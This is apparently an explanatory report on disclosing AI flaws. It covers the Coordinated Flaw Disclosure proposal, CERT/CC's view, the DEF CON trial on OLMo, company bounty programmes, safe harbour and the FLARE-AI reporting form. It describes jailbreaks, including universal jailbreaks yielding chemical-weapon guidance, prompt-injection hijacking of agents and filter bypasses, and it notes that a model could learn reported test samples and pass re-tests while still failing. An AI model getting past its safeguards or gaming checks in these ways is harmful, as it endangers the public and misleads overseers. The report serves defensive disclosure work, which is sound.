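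The proposal defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of a model's design. The vendor therefore has to write down that intent and scope in an expanded **model card**. Many developers already publish model cards to describe a model and its intended uses.

The intent section contains a mission statement and, where possible, precise targets. The vendor of a malware detector might promise to miss no more than one malicious file in ten. The scope section lists known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year. The vendor of a bare language model might say that the model has no protection against **prompt injection**, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

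The card covers the whole system, including any filters around the model. A language model may be able to produce hate speech, but if the vendor says a filter blocks it, users can report any that gets through.

Suppose the vendor of an image generator says that it depicts people in various professions at the demographic rates of the United States. A user then finds that nearly all of its surgeons are men. Under CFD, the case would proceed as follows:

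1. The user submits the prompts and the resulting pictures, and explains how they contradict the card. A single sample is acceptable. The user also says whether the error seems to be a one-off or systematic.
2. The vendor checks whether the samples support the complaint. If they don't, it rejects the report on technical grounds.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and violates its stated intent. If not, it rejects the report.
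4. The vendor may also object to the statistics. If the user made 500 pictures and sent only the 50 that best supported the complaint, the vendor can reject the report or ask for more data.
5. The user can appeal against any rejection to a panel of independent experts. The panel can ask the vendor for data to back up its decision, and can review data that is too sensitive to show the user. If the data does not refute the complaint, the panel can recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection.
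6. Once the vendor or the panel has accepted the report, an automatic system stores the samples and tests the model on them periodically, since a later version may bring the problem back.

The panel is the biggest departure from ordinary CVD, in which a researcher can publish a bug report that the vendor rejects and let other people try the attack. Cattell and colleagues think this works less well for AI, particularly when a complaint is about ethics or politics. A misleading sample could damage trust in a good system, and sometimes only the vendor has the data to show why the sample is misleading.

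The re-testing is a good idea, but the proposal would also let vendors add the reported samples to their training data. A model might then learn to handle those samples and pass every future test while similar prompts still caused the same problem. CERT/CC had a similar worry about Cylance's patch. It would be safer to keep some samples out of training, or to write new prompts of the same kind for each test.

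The proposal also lacks deadlines for its steps. It cites researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI, and waited the customary 90 days before publishing. But it does not specify how long a vendor may spend on triage, or when a user whose report gets no answer can go to the panel. According to the proposal, vendors sometimes reject a report without discussion and then quietly fix the problem. An outside system that tested the samples on the day they arrived would at least leave evidence that the flaw had existed.

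### Vendors that promise little

Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor can avoid most reports by writing a short card. They contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with a sparse card for a model from the French company Mistral, and consider the Mistral card incomplete for a process like theirs. Mistral intended its model as a component for others to adapt, and Cattell and colleagues accept that such an intent excludes many flaws from reporting.

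This is partly reasonable. A company that sells steel does not promise that every bridge made from it will stand, and a developer that says its model has no safeguards has given fair warning. The company that turns the model into a product could make the promises in its own card. But many AI companies do not yet seem ready for this. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

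The proposal handles general-purpose models mainly through a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for something that its model card does not mention, that use comes into scope. Vendors would set a threshold, such as a certain share of users or number of deployments, and review the uses every three or six months. Eventually an independent body might keep a list for the whole industry.

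The panel could consider some user reports before the next review. If someone reported a problem with an unlisted use, the panel could decide whether the use was common and how severe and widespread the harm was. After consulting the vendor, it could accept the report, suggest a change to the card, recommend temporary protections, or decide that the problem deserved public disclosure.

This would help in some cases. If millions of people were asking a vendor's chatbot about their symptoms, the vendor could not ignore bad medical advice simply because the chatbot's card didn't mention medicine. But the clause only determines which uses count, not how accurate the medical advice has to be. In a related case, where an unbiased model does not quite match a demographic target, Cattell and colleagues suggest that the panel might excuse an error within industry standards. Many uses of chatbots have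 no such standards, so the panel would have to invent them.

The threshold for how common a use must be also causes problems. The vendor of a hosted model knows the most about how people use it, but has an incentive to conclude that embarrassing uses are uncommon. For a model with published weights, nobody may know how common a use is. Rare uses can also be very dangerous. Only a tiny fraction of users will ask a chatbot for help while planning suicide, and a rule based on popularity could leave them out.

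Even a precise promise may not cover an important flaw. In Cattell and colleagues' sample card for a malware detector, the vendor promises a false negative rate of 0.1, or one missed file in every ten malicious ones, on each larger customer's accumulated data. Suppose a researcher discovers a trick like the one that fooled Cylance, but no criminal has used it yet. The vendor has kept its promise, because the detector still catches more than nine-tenths of the malicious files that customers actually receive. The researcher would have to rely on the vaguer mission statement, even though Cattell and colleagues consider reports of ways to get past a filter valuable.

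A better solution would be to count implied promises as well as written ones. Spring and colleagues use a definition of vulnerability from CERT/CC that covers violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy". For example, anyone would expect an antivirus program to detect malware after a trivial change to the file, even if the card doesn't say so. The same reasoning could apply outside security, to a helpline chatbot that gives harmful advice. People will disagree about what a vendor has implied, so the panel would have more disputes to settle, but that still seems better than letting vendors decide in advance what anyone can complain about.

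### Who would pay for the panel

The proposal does not say who would appoint the panel's members or pay them. It suggests that the expert panels in other proposals for auditing AI could also hear appeals. It cites as precedents MITRE, which settles disputes over CVE identifiers, and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have procedures for researchers who disagree with a vendor.

Each precedent for the panel has a weakness. MITRE depends on precarious government funding. Bounty platforms earn their money from the vendors whose decisions they review, and auditors often have the same conflict of interest. Funding the panel through a levy on larger AI companies and having a public body choose its members would make it more independent, but would probably require legislation. The panel would also need some power over vendors, because Coordinated Flaw Disclosure lets each vendor decide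 whether to adopt the process, and a company could refuse to hand over its data.

Cattell and colleagues expect the panel to have a light workload because reporters and vendors would resolve the vast majority of cases themselves, as they do with CVEs. This was plausible in 2024 but looks less so after the fake SQLite reports, because under CFD anyone could appeal any rejection. Disputes over statistics also take longer to settle than disputes over whether a line of code exists. The panel could limit its workload by hearing an appeal only after an outside system had reproduced the reported outputs, though it would need exceptions for rare failures and for flaws that the vendor had already fixed.

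AI Village acknowledges that the proposal contains little discussion of its drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested it. A trial of the main parts was arranged for DEF CON in August 2024.

### CERT/CC's alternative

CERT/CC was already handling AI reports through its ordinary process. In 2024 it published a white paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, which Longpre and colleagues describe as part of an effort to extend CVD to AI. Householder, who designed the Vultron protocol, suggested incorporating the paper's content into CERT/CC's existing disclosure guide. In a post on the organisation's issue tracker, *CVD for AI/ML* (2024), he wrote that AI might be a special topic in the guide, much like internet-connected devices.

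CERT/CC's guide repeatedly compares AI with connected devices. In 2014 and 2015, CERT/CC studied what made vulnerabilities in those devices hard to handle, and it later recognised many of the same difficulties in AI. Products contain parts from other companies that the products' makers can't inspect. New vendors are often surprised to receive a vulnerability report, and CERT/CC repeats decades-old arguments with them. It compares their reactions to the stages of grief. If AI companies are mostly going through what makers of connected devices went through ten years earlier, they may need experience more than a new framework.

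Others have taken a similar view. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, wrote for CISA that AI "is a type of software system". Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, recommended applying existing disclosure policies to attacks on AI, such as corrupting training data or copying a model.

CERT/CC agrees with Cattell and colleagues that AI raises some unsettled questions. Its guide says it is not always clear what "fixing" an AI vulnerability might mean, or what disclosure policies people in the field expect. But CERT/CC doubts there is a single right answer, and prefers to adapt its practice as cases come in.

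CERT/CC's approach seems better for security problems, because CERT/CC already has staff, contacts at vendors and a default deadline, and can publish without a vendor's permission. The Cylance case shows that customers can be warned about a flaw even if it has no CVE identifier. But CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability covers only violations of security policy, so biased or harmful output such as the surgeon pictures would not qualify, however strong the evidence.

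CERT/CC's note on Cylance also suggests a cheaper way to handle some disputes than a panel that issues rulings. Skylight fooled the product with about 85% of the malicious files it tried, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. CERT/CC published both figures and noted that an attack would be easy either way. A coordinator could do the same with a complaint about bias, publishing the user's samples, the vendor's statistics and its own opinion of each. This would work for an image generator, which anyone can test by generating more pictures. It would work much less well for a system like Facebook's moderation, because outsiders can't collect a fair sample and the vendor may decline to share one.

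## A trial of flaw reporting: 495 hackers and the OLMo model

On 9 August 2024, at DEF CON in Las Vegas, organisers jokingly told a packed room that nobody there would find a flaw in OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They had deliberately filled the model's documentation with promises that no language model could keep, and they offered money to anyone who proved them wrong. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) counts 495 participants and 200 reports over the next two days.

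The event, Generative Red Team 2, tested Coordinated Flaw Disclosure with a real model, real bounties and a panel to judge the reports. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. At the first Generative Red Team a year earlier, more than 2,000 people had tried to get bad answers out of several companies' models. This time, the organisers also wanted to develop a process for writing and sharing reports, like the one that already exists for software, according to Goldman (2024) in *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance*.

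### How the trial worked

In the system under test, OLMo wrote the answers and a second model, WildGuard, checked for harmful requests and responses. The organisers wrote a new model card, in which they gave scores on standard tests and stated that the designers intended the system to support all common uses of a language model, with WildGuard blocking the harmful ones. Some promises were numerical, such as a claim, mentioned by Shea-Blymyer in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

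Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked on OLMo's safety programme, sat at a table in the corner and played the part of the vendor. AI Village's *Rubric* set out three things for them to judge:

- **Significance:** does the behaviour violate the model card badly enough to justify changing the card or the model?
- **Consistency:** do published tests already cover this behaviour, and does the report agree with them? Anyone disputing an existing test had to meet a higher standard of proof.
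- **Evidence:** did the reporter choose the prompts soundly, and are there enough of them to support the claim?

The rule for payment was simpler. As AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* explained in advance, a reporter got a bounty if their report led the panel to change the documentation. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, and a separate group could hear appeals. McGregor and colleagues say the event paid out $7,400 of its $10,000 pool, but DEF CON's almanack for that year gives $7,850, shared among 48 people.

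### One failure or a pattern

Many participants were used to software bugs, for which one working attack is usually enough to show that a bug exists. They sent the panel single prompts that had produced a harmful answer. Most of these were **jailbreaks**, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

The panel already knew that such prompts existed. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, point out that a leading model that refuses 99% of the prompts it should refuse will still produce billions of toxic answers. If each answer counted as a vulnerability, a company might have to disclose billions separately, even if they all had the same cause. The panel wanted reporters to identify a kind of request on which the model failed more often than its model card stated, or a dangerous use that the card omitted.

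After half a day of judging, the panel raised the bounty from $50 to $500 for a report that changed the card, and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that produced a violation. AI Village announced both changes in its *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. The panel went back over all the reports it had received and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

The $50 tier encouraged people to keep going, but it also gave them a reason to mass-produce jailbreaks. The prize pool would have covered only 200 awards of that size, so at the end of the first day the panel ruled that jailbreaks no longer qualified for $50. Reporters could still earn $500 for a jailbreak if they demonstrated a more general failure.

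The top earner, Dustin Farley, had a typical first day. In his diary of the event, *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he recalls that the panel told him to quote the passage of the model card he was disputing and compare the failure rate it gave with the rate he observed. He had to ask what a model card was. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at 3 a.m. The panel asked for more data, and after another round of revisions he earned his first $500. One of his findings led to a new warning in the card that users could lower the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72% by altering their prompts in a certain way.

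Farley finished with $2,350, including a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that vendors reward reports of single failures, within limits, but make clear from the start that they are looking for systematic ones.

### How many failures count as evidence

Suppose a vendor says in its model card that a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of a certain kind of prompt. A reporter writes 50 such prompts and gets one harmful answer. If the vendor's figure is right and the prompts are independent, the chance that all 50 answers are harmless is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one harmful answer is about 0.64, so the reporter's result is not surprising.

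The chance of exactly *k* failures is C(50, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(50 − *k*), where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* prompts fail. Adding this up for zero to three failures gives 0.982, so the chance of four or more is 0.018. Four harmful answers would therefore be a good reason to doubt the vendor's figure.

Fifty prompts is still a small test. If the true failure rate were 5%, more than twice the promised rate, the reporter would see four or more failures only about a quarter of the time and would usually miss the problem. Farley came to think that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts. The prompts must differ because running one prompt 50 times shows how reliably that prompt fails but little about similar prompts.

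The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the vendor promised. If a vendor says its chatbot will never reveal a customer's medical records, one confirmed case is enough to disprove the claim.

All of this depends on the reporter submitting the whole test. Suppose the reporter ran 200 prompts, threw away 150 that went well and submitted the other 50, including every failure. The table shows how often a system with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would produce each result.

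| Failures in the report | 50 prompts run, all submitted | 200 prompts run, 50 submitted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| At least 2 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| At least 3 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| At least 4 | 0.018 | 0.57 |

A report of four failures in 50 prompts is strong evidence if the reporter ran only those 50. If the reporter secretly ran 200, that result is more likely than not, and the two reports could look the same.

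The organisers recorded every prompt and answer that passed through the event's systems. The panel could look up what else a reporter had tried, so nobody could mislead it by submitting only the failures. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. The logs did not cover private copies of OLMo, which anyone could download and practise on, but the panel could deal with that by asking for a new set of prompts of the same kind.

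New prompts also guard against chance results. If all 495 participants had honestly run 50 prompts each on a system that failed 2% of the time, about nine of them would have seen four or more failures. Those nine would probably have been the ones to send in reports, but few of them would have seen that many failures again with 50 new prompts.

Reporters can still hunt for weak spots by trying hundreds of ideas and keeping the most promising, provided they then measure the failure rate on prompts they didn't use in the search.

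The organisers published the raw data from the event as AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset*, so anyone could check the results. Only the vendor could do this for an ordinary commercial chatbot.

### A warning instead of a repair

The prize for the best single report went to Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, who noticed that the model card did not cover legal advice. Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" that supposedly affected food trucks. OLMo supplied a bill number and described what the bill would do. The first version of the report had eight prompts with statistics for each. The panel wanted 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more.

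In response, the panel updated the card to warn that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was not meant to replace qualified professionals. OLMo itself stayed the same, so it could presumably still have summarised the Nevada bill for another user.

McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning substantially reduces the risk that responsible users will repeat two known incidents, in which lawyers submitted court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented. That seems too optimistic, because few people read a model card before asking a chatbot a question. The participants had not seen another document in which the Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice. The warning is more useful to a company deciding whether to build a legal assistant on OLMo, but it protects the company's customers only if the company acts on it.

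The panel judged flaws against the model card, so a vendor could remove a flaw just by rewriting the card. This is acceptable for a model like OLMo, whose main users are researchers and developers. For a consumer product, it would let a vendor close almost any report by adding a disclaimer. A public catalogue of flaws should at least record separately whether the vendor has warned people about a problem and whether it has changed the system's behaviour.

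McGregor and colleagues see a problem with adding warnings one at a time. OLMo's card allowed every common use until somebody showed it was unsafe, an approach they call **denylisting**. Under **allowlisting**, the vendor lists the uses it supports, and customers assume that the rest are unsupported. They suggest combining the two. They say that a vendor that can't judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting it and making the system refuse such requests. A refusal would have kept OLMo from inventing the bill, but it would also have frustrated people with harmless legal questions.

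### The work of judging

Judging a flaw report was like a small peer review, because each report was a scientific argument. The panel made the easiest checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because they showed a known type of failure rather than a systematic one. Even so, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the judges worked nonstop all weekend to evaluate the reports by hand.

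Better software would have helped, but the organisers had only three months to plan the event and had to adapt four existing programs. None of these let reporters mark each answer as harmful or harmless, so reporters had to describe their judgements in the text of the report. McGregor and colleagues consider the ability to mark answers the most valuable feature to add. They also tried automatic scoring but found it more confusing than useful.

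The judges also needed knowledge that no software could supply. They had to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and whether an answer was harmful if the person asking might have had a good reason. Some content is illegal in one country and celebrated in another. On the second day the organisers required reports to be in English, because the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The judges could consult legal experts, but McGregor and colleagues admit that they coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent similar reports. A vendor with millions of customers would need a much wider range of experts.

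The judges also had to work out which part of the system had failed. While processing reports, they found that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system instructed OLMo to refuse but did not insert a refusal itself, so OLMo could still answer. Many of the reported failures reflected this setup, which the participants had not known about. A vendor could fix it without retraining either model.

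To reduce the workload, McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system like that of Bugcrowd, the bounty company that handled the event's submissions and payments. Bugcrowd can filter reports by how well the sender's earlier ones did. Such filters have become more attractive since the trial because companies now struggle with AI-written reports. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) lists Bugcrowd among those overwhelmed. But a strict filter might have shut out the trial's top earner, who according to DEF CON had never heard of model evaluations before the event. Complete logs may be a better defence, because a vendor can quickly check whether the tests in a report took place.

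### Other crowds and later contests

DEF CON was an unusually easy place to test flaw reporting. The vendor was a non-profit that wanted people to find flaws, and McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without staff on site to talk participants through their reports. A company with a product to sell has more reason to reject a report, and most reporters will never meet the people who judge their reports. The organisers had also promised to publish everything immediately afterwards, so the trial could not show how long an embargo on an AI flaw should last.

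Most participants came from computer security, and most of their reports were about getting past the filter. The panel had suggested other targets, such as groups of people the existing safety tests left out. One participant, a security developer, admits in AI Village's *A series of firsts!* to concentrating on a jailbreak and probably missing easier violations of the card. The trial therefore shows more about handling reports of broken safeguards than about handling complaints of bias.

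Other exercises have recruited more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one in autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States. Its 457 participants tried, among other things, to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. Singapore's government held another, on bias in nine countries and their languages. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), each country sent five testers and one annotator, who checked and graded the testers' submissions. Using an annotator from each country is a sensible answer to the language problem at DEF CON, though it requires one trained judge for every five testers.

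Later competitions have been much larger. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute collected 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave, of which 62,000 succeeded. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses another Gray Swan contest, in which over 400 people attacked 13 models. They broke every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply from one model to another.

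OpenAI wrote the demand for systematic evidence into the rules of its own contest in August 2025. The contest offered $500,000 for new problems in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and each team could submit up to five. On the reproducibility scale in Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), a submission needed an automatic test that demonstrated the problem across variations to earn full marks. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, praised the initiative but wanted OpenAI to explain how it would act on the results, and whether they would lead to "meaningful changes or merely documentation".

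AI Village drew a different lesson from its trial. Its *Generative Red Team 3* acknowledges that vendors found the earlier results hard to use at scale, and that the tests behind OLMo's card were sometimes faulty and could give false assurance. In the third round, participants would earn bounties for finding gaps and errors in the tests themselves. AI Village's website still lists that round as upcoming.

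The large contests also leave out the part of disclosure that causes the most arguments, which is justifying rejections. As AI Village's *Prior Events & GRT2* explains, the organisers of a competition can hand out the prizes without telling the losers why they lost. A company that runs a bounty programme has to justify each refusal to someone who may appeal or publish the flaw.

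## Where an AI flaw can be reported: bounties, legal protection and FLARE-AI

At DEF CON, people who thought they had found a flaw could walk over to a table and argue their case. Outside a contest, they first have to find out who accepts reports. Suppose a researcher discovers a **universal jailbreak**, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. It disguises questions so that chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all explain how to make a chemical weapon.

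Such discoveries are not especially rare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. An attack on one company's model often works on another's, so the researcher ought to warn all four companies, and perhaps others whose models they haven't tried.

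A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system does most of the work of finding the affected vendors and trying to agree on a disclosure date with them. If the flaw were in a chip, a coordinator such as CERT/CC could do this.

### Twelve places to send a report

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems to design their own, FLARE-AI. Four were forms for reporting flaws to OpenAI (which had two), Anthropic and Google. The rest came from security bodies such as CERT/CC and CISA, databases of AI incidents, and 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws. One of the 12 was a proposed OECD standard that some governments use among themselves but the public can't yet fill in.

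Only 3 of the 12 let people report anonymously. Nine had a way to make reports public, and 8 had a process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, to 53, for MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI.

A short form is easier to fill in but may leave out information the company needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the exact version of the model and whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, which greatly affects how urgent it is.

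Some forms accept only vulnerabilities, some accept only incidents, and each uses its own categories of harm, so a researcher can't simply copy answers from one form to the next. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have changed since. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed the disclosure programme they had surveyed and moved its reports to a bug bounty. Under the old programme's rules, anyone who found a vulnerability in several companies' AI services was supposed to send each company a separate report.

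### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It pays for reports of ways to hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around measures such as account bans. SecurityWeek reports a maximum payment of $7,500 for a severe problem that can be reproduced consistently and comes with a suggested fix.

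A hijacking attack qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends the same victim 20 malicious emails has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).

OpenAI's bounty excludes jailbreaks, and its examples are getting a model to use rude language or to repeat something anyone could find with a search engine. A company would understandably not want to pay for those, given how many single jailbreaks the DEF CON panel had to send back. But the rule also excludes the chemical-weapon jailbreak.

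OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for jailbreaks of that kind. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all of the program's ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. Applications were open for three weeks, so a researcher who made the same discovery a month later would have had to wait for another campaign.

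Anthropic's public bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code. The May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead. A separate list of Anthropic's voluntary commitments gives a different email address for these reports. Under the bounty policy, Anthropic may also pay $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. At DEF CON, a report that changed the documentation could earn $500.

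Like OpenAI, Anthropic has paid invited testers for serious jailbreaks. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that people could use to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, because of an alleged jailbreak that unlocked help with cyberattacks. When the model returned, Anthropic started a more open programme for reporting such jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies about the same jailbreak. They suspect that Anthropic opened up in cybersecurity because of outside pressure, since the risk from weapons is no less severe.

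Google's AI bounty covers security problems such as the theft of a model's weights. Longpre and colleagues found that it covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines, and that Google sends complaints about content to other channels. Google paid $17 million in bug bounties in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, but that figure is not specific to AI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of Google's other channels, the thumbs-down button beside an answer and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak technique, as opposed to one bad answer, and Google did not promise to respond to reports made through either.

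Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks, given a few examples. Both claims could be true, because making a model resist every possible disguise may take years, while building a filter for one known disguise may take days. That filter alone would be a good enough reason to accept the report.

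SpaceXAI also excludes problems with its models from its bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### Who else the researcher may tell

The programmes that pay the most have the strictest secrecy rules. In Anthropic's invite-only programme, participants may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who has signed one of these agreements may warn a second company that its model has the same flaw.

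This gives our researcher a reason to tell everyone else before approaching the paid programmes. But OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any formal route for reporting jailbreaks.

If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to give instructions for a chemical weapon, it is reasonable to keep the chatbot's answers secret, and perhaps the exact prompts. The instructions are still dangerous after the chatbot has stopped giving them, whereas the details of a router bug are mostly harmless to people who have installed the vendor's patch. But this danger does not justify hiding that the jailbreak existed, or that the company took eight months to fix it.

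Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA along these lines. It would cover the harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a deadline had passed. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developer whose model was affected.

The rules of Anthropic's public bounty come closer to ordinary vulnerability disclosure. Researchers may publish, but should wait for written confirmation before mentioning a vulnerability to anyone else. They can report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. So it seems a researcher can report the same weakness to Google straight away, provided they don't reveal that Anthropic has it too.

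### Safe harbour

To find the jailbreak, the researcher had to ask chatbots for things the companies forbid. A company could respond by suing or by closing the researcher's account, which might end the project. It may also struggle to tell a researcher from a criminal, because both would type much the same prompts.

A **safe harbour** protects people who test in good faith. Anthropic's bounty policy includes one, promising that the company won't take legal action over research that follows the policy. Testers must not harm Anthropic's systems, get into other people's accounts, or exploit a vulnerability further than needed to prove it exists. They also must not make disclosure conditional on payment.

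This promise would be little help with the chemical-weapon jailbreak, because it applies to research within the policy and the policy excludes jailbreaks. It also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could presumably still close the account. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. No company can make promises on behalf of a prosecutor or a competitor, so a researcher who tests four companies' chatbots needs a safe harbour from each.

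In 2024 Longpre and others proposed a safe harbour for AI evaluation. They asked developers to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Zhu and colleagues describe the argument for legal protection as the first step in the work that led to FLARE-AI.

The protections companies have granted since then mostly cover conventional security research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing safe harbours may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because so many security programmes exclude them. The Fable 5 channel is an improvement, but it covers only one kind of jailbreak in one company's model.

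Legislation has not filled the gap. American copyright rules contain limited exemptions for research on protected systems. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) looked at a related group, researchers who use AI to find bugs in other software. None of the ten bills contains a safe harbour for them, though the bills don't forbid their research either, because they regulate developers.

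Some evidence of AI flaws is illegal to possess. A researcher who saves a picture to prove that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may be committing a crime, whatever the company has promised. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems gave any guidance about this.

### The proposal of March 2025

In March 2025, 34 authors led by Longpre set out a plan for dealing with these problems together. The plan grew out of a 2024 workshop, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads a team at the university that responds to AI security problems, spoke at the workshop and became a co-author.

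Under the plan, researchers would describe each flaw once, in a standard format that every company could understand. They would also follow rules of engagement, which limit what testers may do. Anthropic's bounty policy includes such rules for ordinary security testing.

Developers would then run disclosure programmes that accepted a broad range of flaws, and would protect the people who reported them. The researcher with the jailbreak would have had a place to report it at all four companies. Finally, a coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose system had the flaw. The researcher wouldn't need to know which developers were affected, and competitors would hear about a report even if one company kept quiet about it.

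The three parts depend on one another. A standard report is of little use if the company's rules exclude the flaw it describes, and a coordination centre can't do much for a researcher who is afraid to contact it.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) praise the 2025 paper's thorough account of law and policy, but note that flaw disclosure in general usually deals with problems one report at a time. That suits a jailbreak but not a harm that becomes visible only across many reports.

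### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the reporting form and part of the coordination. It is an open-source website that takes reports about any general-purpose AI system, and it begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers sort the report into one of four types: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The chemical-weapon jailbreak has not yet hurt anyone but could help a criminal, so it would be filed as a vulnerability, in Longpre and colleagues' looser sense of the word. If the third answer is yes, the website does not accept the material and instead tells the person which authorities to contact.

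The form then shows only the questions that fit the case. It requires six fields, compared with at least 18 on CISA's form, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. Some of the optional fields address problems that came up in earlier attempts at AI disclosure. For example, a reporter can give a session identifier, which lets a company find the conversation in its logs even if it has since changed the model. Reporters can also include statistics on how often the flaw appears.

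At the end, the website produces a machine-readable file in which every answer has a standard label. A program can read the name of the affected model, identify its developer and suggest where to send the report. It can also convert the file into the formats that CERT/CC and others already use. The reporter can choose recipients from a list and send the report to all of them at once, or download it without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default.

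The paper gives a sample file about a known attack, in which a researcher works out part of a model's weights from its answers to carefully chosen queries. The file records the flaw's severity, the access an attacker needs, and the reporter's plan to publish within 30 days.

The sample also suggests that a standard form can still be filled in incorrectly. It lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system but describes a researcher extracting the weights of two other models, ada and babbage. The report would still reach the right company, because all three models are OpenAI's. But it also answers yes to the question about harm, although it describes an experiment, so it would be filed with real-world incidents. The form makes reports easier to sort, but someone still has to read them to catch such mistakes.

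### What the experts wanted

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others came from places such as CERT/CC, incident databases and bounty platforms. Some of the security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

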